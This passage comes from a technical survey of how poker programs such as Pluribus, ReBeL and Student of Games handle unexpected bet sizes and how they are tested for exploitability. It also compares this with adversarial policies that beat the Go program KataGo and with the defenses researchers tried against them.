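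Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for games with more than two players, and CFR may not reach one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed only for a program that consistently beats strong humans. Exploitability is also much less meaningful in these games, because it measures a strategy against an equilibrium, and a player who follows an equilibrium can still lose on average.

The other obstacle is the size of the calculation, which grows exponentially with the number of players. Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which was practical from the turn onwards. Brown and Sandholm think that useful search on the flop with more than three players is probably impossible unless the program stops before the end of the hand. They estimate that stopping early cut the computation and memory by at least five orders of magnitude. DeepStack also stopped early, but its neural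 network had to learn from millions of solved positions.

### Several strategies at the search limit

A search that stops early must assign values to the positions where it stops. Brown and colleagues show why one value for each position isn't enough in games with hidden information, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which results involving scissors count double. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and looks only one move ahead. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero to player 1, so the search rates every strategy as equally good.

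Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, supposes that the search returns 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors. That would be harmless if player 2 never changed strategy, but player 2 could switch to always playing paper and win 0.6 points a round.

The remedy is to let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game when the search reaches its limit. Each position there has one value for each strategy. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions that look identical to them, since otherwise they could respond to player 1's secret choice. The table shows player 1's average points if the opponent can choose always rock, always paper or always scissors.

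| Player 1's mix of rock, paper and scissors | Against always rock | Against always paper | Against always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −0.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0%, 80%, 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 |

With all three strategies available, the solver finds the equilibrium in the second row, because every other mix loses to at least one of them. Without "always scissors", it would choose the third row. Omitting a continuation strategy can therefore weaken the solver's play, just as omitting a bet size can.

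Brown and colleagues prove that the solution is part of an equilibrium of the full game if the list of strategies is complete and the values are exact. A complete list is impossible in hold'em, but they got strong results with ten strategies or fewer. One reason is that the opponent chooses a strategy separately at each point they can distinguish, so ten strategies at 100 such points allow 10^100 combinations.

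### Modicum and the comparison with translation

They tested the method in Modicum, a two-player program. On the flop, Modicum lets the opponent choose from four strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. To make the folding version, it multiplies every folding probability by ten and rescales. A hand that folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20% would then fold 71%, call 21% and raise 7%. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the altered versions would do as well against it as the original, because players in equilibrium mix only between actions that earn the same on average.

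For the first betting round, Modicum uses a list of ten strategies. It builds the list by solving the round with the current strategies, computing an approximate best response to the solution, adding that response to the list and repeating.

Brown and colleagues compared this approach with the pseudo-harmonic mapping in two-round flop hold'em. The opponent opened with a bet of 0.75 times the pot, while the simplified game included only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. With one value per position at the depth limit, search was more exploitable than translation. With more values it was significantly less exploitable, and with 16 it was nearly as hard to exploit as a program that had the 0.75 bet in its simplified game. Solving to the end of the hand would have been slightly better but required a calculation about 10,000 times as large.

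All the results fit on a chart that ends at 14 mbb/h, so losses were small even with translation. In Brown and Sandholm's 2017 test, the same mapping had an exploitability of 1,465 mbb/h with the same bet size missing. The opponent in that test could use the missing size throughout the hand, but here only as the opening bet, which probably explains much of the difference.

The search still relied on neighbouring bet sizes to value the positions at its limit, averaging the values of the matching positions after a half-pot bet and a pot-sized bet. But it used the real bet to work out its replies within the round.

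Modicum also played two programs that use only a stored strategy. The table gives its win rates in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Modicum's designers deliberately avoided bet sizes that were probably missing from the two opponents' simplified games, so the opponents' translation errors should account for little of these margins. Modicum needed 700 core hours to prepare and ran on a four-core processor. When an opponent bet a new size in the first round, Modicum added that size, spent 30 seconds solving the whole round again and stored the solution for later hands. Libratus had needed a night to make a similar repair.

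A local best response attacker that could use a range of unfamiliar bet sizes on the flop lost 1,377 ± 115 mbb/h to Modicum. Brown and colleagues conclude that the program "is never vulnerable to off-tree opponent actions". The test doesn't support so strong a claim, because the attacker could only fold or call on the turn and river. Even without that limit, its losses would be weak evidence that the program is safe.

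### Which bets Pluribus rounds and which it solves

Pluribus plays with blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $10,000, or 100 big blinds, per player. Its blueprint strategy contains between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, with the most detail in the first round. How Pluribus handles an opponent's off-tree bet depends on the round, the size of the bet and the number of players left in the hand.

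| Situation | Pluribus's response |
|---|---|
| First round, raise within $100 of a blueprint size | Rounds it and follows the blueprint |
| First round, raise more than $100 from every blueprint size, at most four players left | Searches |
| First round, raise more than $100 from every blueprint size, five or six players left | Rounds it and follows the blueprint |
| Flop, turn or river, any missing size | Adds the exact size and searches again from the start of the round |

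When Pluribus rounds an opponent's bet, it chooses at random between the two neighbouring sizes, using the pseudo-harmonic probabilities. Suppose the blueprint has raises to $300 and $500. A player raises to $400, everyone else folds, and Pluribus is in the big blind. The raise is exactly $100 from both sizes, so it doesn't trigger a search. Pluribus must pay $300 to win $550, so it needs to win 35.3% of the time to break even if there is no more betting. The figure would be 30.8% for a raise to $300 and 38.1% for a raise to $500.

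If Pluribus calls, the flop search starts from the real pot of $850 instead of $650 or $1,050. This avoids Claudico's problem of carrying the wrong pot size through the hand. Pluribus's estimate of the opponent's range may still be slightly wrong, because it is based on the blueprint's strategy for the rounded raise.

The limit on the number of players leaves a larger gap. If the first player to act raises to an unusual size, the second faces the raise with all six players still in the hand, and the third faces it with at least five. Pluribus would round the raise in either seat, however far it was from a known size. In the fourth seat, it could search if the second and third players had both folded.

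On the later rounds Pluribus always searches, usually with no more than five raise sizes. Brown and Sandholm give the example of an opponent who bets $150 when the program has considered only $100 and $200. Pluribus adds $150 to the options at that point and solves again from the start of the betting round.

Pluribus starts its search at the beginning of the current betting round because the search is unsafe, meaning that it relies on an assumption about how opponents played before the starting point. Starting there limits the assumption to earlier rounds, so the solver can allow for opponents who have played differently at any point in the current one.

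Solving the round again can also leave Pluribus without a sensible plan for following up an action it has already taken. Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally good, and Pluribus chose A because the first solution always did. If the second solution always chooses B, its plan for play after A may be nonsense, because that solution never reaches that point. Pluribus therefore fixes the probabilities of the actions it has already taken with its actual hand, but leaves those for its other possible hands free to change, along with all the opponents' probabilities.

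When Pluribus searches in the first betting round, the search stops at the end of that round. On the flop, if more than two players were in at the start of the round, it stops at the turn or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. Each remaining player, including Pluribus, then chooses among four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it, which multiply the probability of folding, calling or raising by five. In Modicum only the opponent had this choice, which made the program too cautious.

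When the search stops at a depth limit after an off-tree bet, its final positions may not exist in the blueprint. Pluribus then uses the nearest ones that do, chosen by a deterministic version of the pseudo-harmonic mapping. This rounding introduces error into its estimates of what happens later in the hand, but its reply still accounts for the real bet. When the search runs to the end of the hand, it doesn't need this step.

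### Ten thousand hands in each format

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Each had won at least $1 million at poker, and the group included all four professionals who had lost to Libratus. The players divided $50,000 according to their results.

Pluribus won 48 mbb/h with a standard error of 25. The researchers calculated this with AIVAT, a method also used for DeepStack that reduces the effect of luck, and estimated that it cut the variance by a factor of about nine. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/h. Including the 13 hands played beyond the planned 10,000 would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb/h, so a few large pots could still change the result noticeably.

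In the other format, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 32 mbb/h across all 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 15. To further reduce the effect of luck, the researchers replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. The copies couldn't adapt to their opponent or work together.

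Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added Linus Loeliger as an opponent. Many consider him the best six-player cash-game specialist. The source gives losses in big blinds per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/h.

| Player | Loss in big blinds per 100 hands | Loss in mbb/h | Standard error in mbb/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 4.0 | 40 | 22 |
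| Chris Ferguson | 2.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| All three | 2.3 | 23 | – |

Loeliger's result is consistent with breaking even, and only Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own.

### Unusual bets and a small budget

Pluribus learned entirely by playing against itself, and its bet sizes stood out to the professionals. Michael Gagliano said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) that it made several plays humans "simply are not making at all", especially in how much it bet. Elias told WJCT's *Bet On The Bot* that it often made huge bets and bluffs, and that he had begun to bet bigger himself. In the Daily Herald, Les recalled a hand in which Pluribus held three twos, bet about $3,000, three times the pot, and then folded when an opponent went all-in. In these comments, the players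 described Pluribus's own bets, not how it responded to unusual bet sizes from them.

Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus's blueprint had taken about 6 million core hours. During play, Pluribus used two processors and less than 128 gigabytes of memory. Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds, and the program averaged 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself.

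### How thoroughly the professionals could probe it

Brown and Sandholm suggest that Pluribus's fairly steady results over the 10,000 hands mean that the humans found no exploitable weakness. The sample is too small to support much of that claim. The standard error was 25 mbb/h for the whole experiment, which makes it about 50 mbb/h for the difference between the two halves. The professionals could have cut Pluribus's win rate to zero halfway through, and the drop would not have been distinguishable from luck.

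The players also had little chance to look for weaknesses together, as Libratus's opponents had done every night. The researchers assigned them aliases and asked them not to discuss the experiment until it ended. Half of the 13 played 2,560 hands or fewer, and the players were competing with one another for the prize money.

Brown and Sandholm say that measuring the effect of each new technique would have taken too many resources because luck plays a large part in no-limit poker. They didn't report a test with a local best response attacker or a comparison of the first-round rounding with search. They justify the mapping by citing earlier measurements in two-player games, where it was less exploitable than other translation rules. Nobody in either experiment set out to test the weakest case, a very unusual opening raise from the first seat, against the two players who must round it.

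## Agents trained across many bet sizes, 2020 to 2026

Pluribus had a blueprint with a fixed list of raises, and its search covered only some of the bets missing from that list. Most later poker agents have no blueprint and learn by playing against themselves. Some of their designers vary the bet sizes and stacks between training hands so that an odd amount in a real match is less unfamiliar. Several agents also search during play and include the opponent's actual bet in the search. These agents have strong match results, but their designers have hardly tested them against an opponent who chooses odd sizes on purpose.

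### ReBeL

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes ReBeL, a program from Facebook AI Research. Like DeepStack, ReBeL uses a neural network to value the positions where its search stops. DeepStack's network was trained on random ranges, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the positions would never come up. ReBeL's network instead learns from positions the program reaches in games against itself.

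In a shortened game that starts on the turn with $2,000 in the pot, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while ReBeL came about as close to an equilibrium as 125 iterations of CFR on that whole game.

ReBeL's training treats both players' ranges as part of the position. Suppose two players each hold one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how often they would take each action with each card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. Everyone hears the announcements, so everyone can update both ranges. Both versions call for the same strategies, but in the second neither player knows anything the other doesn't. A position in the second version consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card in each player's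 range, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card. A program can learn values for such positions much as a chess program does.

In each training hand, ReBeL solves the next stretch of play, using its current network to estimate the values of the positions where that stretch ends. It stores the result as a training example, moves to one of those positions and repeats the process until the hand is over. It has one of the players act at random a quarter of the time to reach positions that its own strategy would avoid.

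ReBeL considers at most nine actions at each decision, but it was trained on varied bet sizes and on starting stacks between $5,000 and $25,000. In the shortened game, each bet size in training varied by up to a tenth of the pot in either direction.

Varying stack sizes in training may help more than varying bet sizes. If the pot on the flop is $1,000, each player has $19,500 left, and a $750 bet is called, the pot becomes $2,500 and each stack $18,750, or 7.5 times the pot. Players who started the hand with $16,000 would reach the same ratio after a half-pot bet and a call, with $2,000 in the pot and $15,000 left in each stack. Training with varied stacks can therefore cover very similar later betting even if nobody bets $750. It may still not cover the range of an opponent who favours that size.

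When an opponent bets an amount that ReBeL's search did not include, ReBeL adds the bet to the subgame and solves it, as Pluribus did after the first betting round.

### Solving without the opponent's strategy

During training, ReBeL knows both players' strategies and can calculate both ranges exactly. In a match it doesn't know its opponent's strategy. Brown and colleagues illustrate the danger with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which results involving scissors count double. Suppose the program moves second, without seeing the first move. It solves for the opponent's strategy and gets 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. If it then always plays paper, which is a best response to that mixture, an opponent who knows how the program works can beat it every time with scissors.

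ReBeL instead picks a random iteration of its solver and assumes that both players followed the strategies from that iteration. Its reply in any one game may be extreme, such as always playing rock, but that does no harm if it chooses this reply 40% of the time. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL plays close to an equilibrium on average if its value network is accurate, but they acknowledge using a faster search for poker that is not theoretically sound.

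Schmid objects that the method needs the search during play to match the search during training, including how far it looks ahead and how long it runs. Re-solving with opt-out payoffs, as DeepStack does, needs only a good value function. An off-tree bet adds a branch to the search during play, so it matches the training search less closely, although the random bet sizes in training probably reduce the mismatch.

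### ReBeL's results

ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/h (standard error 5) and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/h (standard error 4). Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/h. ReBeL also played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals in the Libratus match, and won by 165 mbb/h (standard error 69). Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 mbb/h (standard error 78), so the difference could be luck. Kim could bet any amount, but he had only a quarter as many hands as in 2017 to look for a weakness.

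ReBeL never took more than five seconds to make a decision. Brown and colleagues withheld the poker code partly because the program can compute a strategy for any stack and any bet size within seconds, which would make it useful for cheating. Outsiders therefore can't test the original program against unusual bet sizes.

Professionals were already preparing with programs of this kind. According to Schmid, Doug Polk, who had played against Claudico, used Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, to work out strategies for his match against Daniel Negreanu. The match ended in 2021 with Polk about $1.2 million ahead.

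### Student of Games and its single raise size

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents one algorithm that plays chess, Go, heads-up no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a hidden player. Its search starts from a small tree and alternates between CFR updates and adding new positions. In poker, it adds positions only ten times per search and runs 100 updates before each addition.

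The program also uses very few bet sizes. According to the paper's supplement, it can fold, check or call, or make one size of bet or raise. It draws that size uniformly at random from 0.5 to 1 times the pot at the start of each hand, both in training and in matches. Stack sizes vary only in training. According to the main text, the program has four or five actions, so it may also have been able to go all-in.

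When the opponent takes an action that the previous search didn't include, Student of Games returns to the last position that the search did include, adds a branch for the action, and solves again from there. This resembles the more compute-intensive form of Brown and Sandholm's nested solving, which also starts before the bet. Student of Games needs less computation because its network supplies the values of the opponent's other options, so the program doesn't have to solve them.

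Schmid and colleagues argue that the restriction is safe. Earlier agents played the full game well with only a few bet sizes, and DeepStack's results against local best response suggest that "there is not an easy exploit" if the agent sees the opponent's full actions.

The argument holds for the agent's own bets but is weaker for bets the opponent hasn't made yet. In self-play both players use the short menu, so the network learns values for opponents who also raise between half the pot and the pot.

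The clairvoyance game, in which the bettor's hands are either unbeatable or worthless, shows how large the error could be. Compared with always checking, the bettor earns 0.21 pots more per hand if it can bet 0.75 pots, and 0.42 more if it can go all-in for five pots. If the pot is $1,000 and the network values the position as if the opponent could bet only $750, when they can really go all-in for $5,000, it undervalues the opponent's range by about $200, or two big blinds. The program can still call the all-in bet at the right rate, but earlier in the hand it lets the opponent reach such positions for too little money. Real ranges are rarely so extreme, and the example doesn't apply if the menu includes all-in.

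DeepStack's results also give only limited support for using a single bet size, because its search always included all-in and usually several other bets. Schmid, the lead developer of Student of Games, writes in his thesis that experiments with DeepStack showed it was critical to include fold, call, all-in and a bet of about the size of the pot.

Student of Games beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/h over 3.1 million hands. Schmid and colleagues describe the 3 as a 95% confidence margin in the text and as a standard error in the results table, but the advantage is small either way. The program's exploitability in Leduc hold'em doesn't show how well it handles unusual bet sizes, because the researchers used a version in which every bet has a fixed size.

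### RL-CFR and the choice of sizes

ReBeL's designers chose its basic bet sizes, and Student of Games draws its size at random. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) trains a small network to choose sizes for each situation. The network takes only public information as input: the shared cards, the pot, the stacks, the players' positions and the earlier bets. It outputs up to three sizes in addition to fold, call and all-in.

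For each of the three raise sizes, the network produces two numbers between −1 and 1, *x* and *y*. If *y* is negative, the program leaves that size out. Otherwise it includes a raise of 2.5(*x* + 1) times the pot, so *x* = −0.6 means a pot-sized raise. To score a menu, the program solves the position twice, once with the suggested sizes and once with a default menu of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the pot. The reward is the difference in the position's value for the player to act.

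The menu does not depend on the players' ranges, because the ranges change with every CFR iteration and changing the menu with them could stop the solver from converging. Both searches use a replication of ReBeL's value network. Li and colleagues trained it only with the default menu, so that any improvement would come from the choice of sizes.

The network often chooses sizes that few designers would. In one hand with eight big blinds in the pot on the turn, its only bet besides all-in was the minimum of one big blind, which by the program's estimate was worth 42 mbb more than the default menu. In another, the ReBeL replication bet the pot on the flop, and the network's only raises were the minimum and all-in, for an estimated gain of 142 mbb. These figures are the program's own estimates for single positions, but they give a rough idea of how much a search could misjudge a position by leaving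 a small raise out of the opponent's options.

RL-CFR beat the replication of ReBeL by 64 ± 11 mbb/h over 600,000 hands. Each program had access to the other's strategy, so neither had to deal with an unexpected bet. The result measures how much a program gains from choosing its own bet sizes well, not how the replication would handle unexpected sizes from an opponent whose strategy it couldn't access.

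Against Slumbot, RL-CFR won 84 ± 17 mbb/h over 250,000 hands. In this match it had to respond to bets outside its search, so it added each such bet and solved again. The replication had beaten Slumbot by 18 ± 16 mbb/h, so choosing the sizes added 66 mbb/h. Slumbot probably had to translate many of RL-CFR's bets, while the replication never translated any. Choosing the sizes gained about the same amount against Slumbot as against the replication, so Slumbot's translation errors seem to have contributed little, although the margin of error on the 66 mbb/h is more than 20.

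Choosing bet sizes worked better than adding more of them. RL-CFR beat a version with six fixed sizes plus all-in by 23 mbb/h, and that version took about one and a half times as long to run. RL-CFR also won by 21 mbb/h against a version that solved three fixed menus of sizes and kept the best, and RL-CFR took a third as long.

Li and colleagues also measured exploitability in more than 10,000 random river positions and found 17 mbb/h for RL-CFR and 20 for the replication. They don't specify which bet sizes the best response could use. The river is also the last betting round, so errors can't grow in later rounds.

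### Agents that play without search

Other agents do no solving during a hand and instead use a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs the probability of each action. AlphaHoldem, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2022, plays heads-up no-limit hold'em this way. Li and colleagues credit it with showing that strong programs need little computing power. They also warn that without CFR it has weaker theoretical guarantees and may be exploitable, though they give no figure for its exploitability.

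If such an agent's network receives the bet amount as a number, it can respond to any size, based on the sizes used in its training. If it receives one of a fixed list of sizes, the program must first translate an unfamiliar bet to a size on the list, as Tartanian did. Either way, the program doesn't check its response by solving the position. Schmid and colleagues point out that an agent that can't search has to learn everything it needs in training.

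In Leduc hold'em with fixed bets, the best run of A2C, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, had an exploitability of 78 mbb/h. DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, had an exploitability of about 900. Tabular Q-learning, a simpler method of the same type, reached about 1,300, more than the 1,000 that a player loses by always folding. Good poker requires mixing actions at random, and methods that always pick the highest-valued action can't do that.

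In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, with more than 7,000 training runs. Special algorithms based on game theory did not outperform well-tuned general policy gradient methods. Policy gradient methods, such as A2C, raise the probability of actions that have done well. Many researchers had built the special algorithms because they believed policy gradient methods failed in games with hidden information. The general methods that did well limit the size of each update and reward the program for keeping its play random.

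The comparison measured exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points each. One was Liar's Dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. All have a short list of legal moves, so none can test an agent's response to a bet size it never trained on. Rudolph and colleagues also criticize the usual alternative, matches between programs, because program A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. The same objection applies to ranking hold'em agents by their winnings against Slumbot.

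### What the attackers could bet

Local best response, the low-compute attacking program from 2016, is still the most common test of exploitability in hold'em. In 2016, researchers let it use up to 56 bet sizes, but developers of newer agents, as late as 2026, have let it use far fewer.

| Agent | Bets available to the attacker | Agent's winnings, mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Supremus (2020) | None, only fold or call | 951 ± 96 |
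| ARMAC (2020), a network without search | None, only fold or call | −460 ± 260 |
| Student of Games (2021) | None, only fold or call | 434 ± 9 |
| ReBeL (2020) | Pot and all-in, on the turn and river | 881 ± 94 |

Schmid and colleagues compiled the first three results, and the fourth is from Brown and colleagues. ARMAC's loss is reason for caution about agents that don't search, since the attacker beat it without betting. The other three agents passed, but their attacker never used an unusual bet size. Full Cards had also passed such a test in 2016, then lost heavily once the attacker could use unusual sizes. These agents solve for unusual bets instead of translating them as Full Cards did, so a similar collapse is unlikely, but the tests in the table couldn't have detected one.

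The papers on ReBeL, Student of Games and RL-CFR also don't report tests against either of the stronger kinds of attacker, the trained ones from Timbers and colleagues or the search-based ones from Milec and colleagues.

ReBeL's designers trained it on varied bets and stacks, but they calculated its exploitability in a shortened game with one set of shared cards, one stack size and the standard bets. Allowing the best response in that game to use other sizes, such as 0.3 or 3 times the pot, would directly measure how much varied training and solving protect an agent from bets it hasn't seen.

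## Adversarial attacks on Go programs compared with off-tree bets

Developers of the newer poker agents have rarely tested them against an opponent trained to beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran that test on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat the attackers. Like a player making an off-tree bet, the attacker leads a strong program into a position that its training didn't prepare it for. Search removed most of the loss from off-tree bets in poker, but in Go it only lowered the attackers' win rate.

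### Training an opponent for KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing itself. Its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human beyond about 128 visits per move.

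The attackers trained in much the same way, except that they played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When an attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Attackers began with random networks, so they first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Once they won often enough, they moved on to stronger versions, and later to versions that searched more.

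One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It had learned to get KataGo to pass early, and two passes in a row end a game of Go. KataGo passed when it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and then lost by an average of 86 points.

The researchers next barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the attacker lost every game. The ban created a new weakness, because in some positions every move except a pass loses stones. Another attacker learned to set up those positions. One of the Alberta patches for action translation also created a new weakness.

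### The ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against the patched KataGo. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, and someone with a few months' experience might find one. Yet KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

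Training this attacker took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The results at one million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each. On a public Go server, the attacker earned a novice's rank.

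People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on that server, a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. Shin had planned to play ordinary good Go, avoiding fights and holding territory.

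### Three defenses

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. After further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defenses. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might explain why KataGo misjudged large groups.

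The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version, all of which won by capturing rings.

| Version of KataGo or its replacement | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, five months of training on rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, one year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
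| May 2024, 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

Every defense in the table failed against an attacker that had time to adapt. The rows don't measure a trend in KataGo's resistance, because each attacker had a different amount of training. The transformer's result is the least surprising, since its attacker used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer did.

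Training KataGo on a particular attack protected it from that attack and took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training. That experiment also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from.

### Why search did more for poker

The designers of a poker blueprint know which bet sizes they left out, so a program can recognize an off-tree bet during play by comparing it with a list of the included sizes. KataGo has no such list, because its training allowed every legal move, and its network evaluates a position with a ring of stones as readily as any other. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The score barely changes between them and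 the best move stays the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. A few of the network's internal channels also respond strongly to the ring, but KataGo has no mechanism that treats this as a warning.

Search in Go also depends on the faulty evaluations. To choose which move to explore, KataGo gives each one the score

average value + *α* · *p* · √(*N* − 1)/(1 + *n*),

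where *p* is the probability that the network gives the move, *N* is the number of positions in the tree below the current one, *n* is the number below that move, and *α* is a constant. The same rule, seen from the other side, governs the opponent's moves.

Suppose the opponent has a move that starts the capture of a ring. The network gives it a probability of 1% and rates it one percentage point worse for the opponent than an obvious alternative, which has the other 99%. With *α* = 1, the capturing move gets about 50 of the first 10,000 visits. If the capture later needs a second move that the network rates the same way, that move gets none of those 50 visits. In games that KataGo lost with ten million visits, its last chance to save the ring came, on average, about eight moves before the capture.

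*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports the same dependence in a chess network. In one puzzle, search finds the solution only because the network correctly evaluates a position along the way. Otherwise, the search would drop that line.

More search still helps in some positions. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and KataGo found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

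Nested subgame solving, which Libratus used from the turn onwards, follows the betting to a fold or a showdown, where the rules determine the payoff, so it doesn't need a network to evaluate the new position. With only one card to come, that calculation is small enough to finish. A full game of Go is far too long to search this way. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo lost its last chance to save the ring at move 189, and play continued for another 109 moves.

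Small local problems in Go are an exception. When search can reach a definite result in them, a bad evaluation mainly slows it down. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) covers a problem with a rare pattern in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones to capture stones in return. The network's values for some positions were the reverse of the truth, perhaps because the pattern was too rare in training. A solver that reused results across similar positions corrected these values sooner and ran about 11 times faster.

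Bet sizes lie on a line, so each size Libratus added overnight narrowed the gap on both sides of it. Rings can't be ordered this way. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense experiments, Wu lists some of the ways rings vary, including their size, the space inside them, and whether they are racing to capture a group outside. He argues that little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings, and that self-play produces too few rings to teach it the rest.

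### How far the analogy holds

The analogy is most convincing about where the weakness comes from. In both games, a program trains against opponents that never lead it into certain positions, and a real opponent who does can profit without playing well. Alberta's naïvePA ignored its own cards, and KataGo's attacker plays like a novice. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but neither kind of program reached one for the full game. The poker blueprints came close to an equilibrium of a simplified game that left out some bet sizes, and KataGo trained on the full game without reaching one.

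*Search-contempt* (2025) gives a chess example of how self-play can leave such a weakness in place. A network rated a losing position as almost even (0.004), when a better estimate was −0.82. Ordinary search didn't visit the position during self-play, so the training games couldn't correct the error. The paper's modified search is designed to find such positions.

The main objection to the comparison is that a missing table entry differs from a generalization error. In a blueprint program, the loss comes from the translation rule, a separate part that the designers wrote and can replace without recomputing the blueprint. KataGo's network does evaluate ring-shaped groups, but it does so wrongly, by extending what it learned from other groups. It has no separate rule to replace, and after training on some rings it still misjudges others.

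Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones, then uses the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, to stop it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the method as difficult for humans to learn. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network failed to learn the one shape where it decides the game. KataGo's model of the rules was already complete, so adding an option, as a poker solver does, wouldn't have helped.

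The analogy therefore explains why an opponent profits, but it is a poor guide to preventing this. Both Go teams mention CFR, the method behind the poker programs, as a possible defense, though Wang and colleagues add that it is hard to scale to games with so many states.

### Poker agents that use learned values

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games can detect an unexpected bet, as the older poker programs can. Like KataGo, they rely on a value network wherever their search stops early, and that network could be wrong about unusual positions. For DeepStack, this risk is limited to the first two betting rounds.

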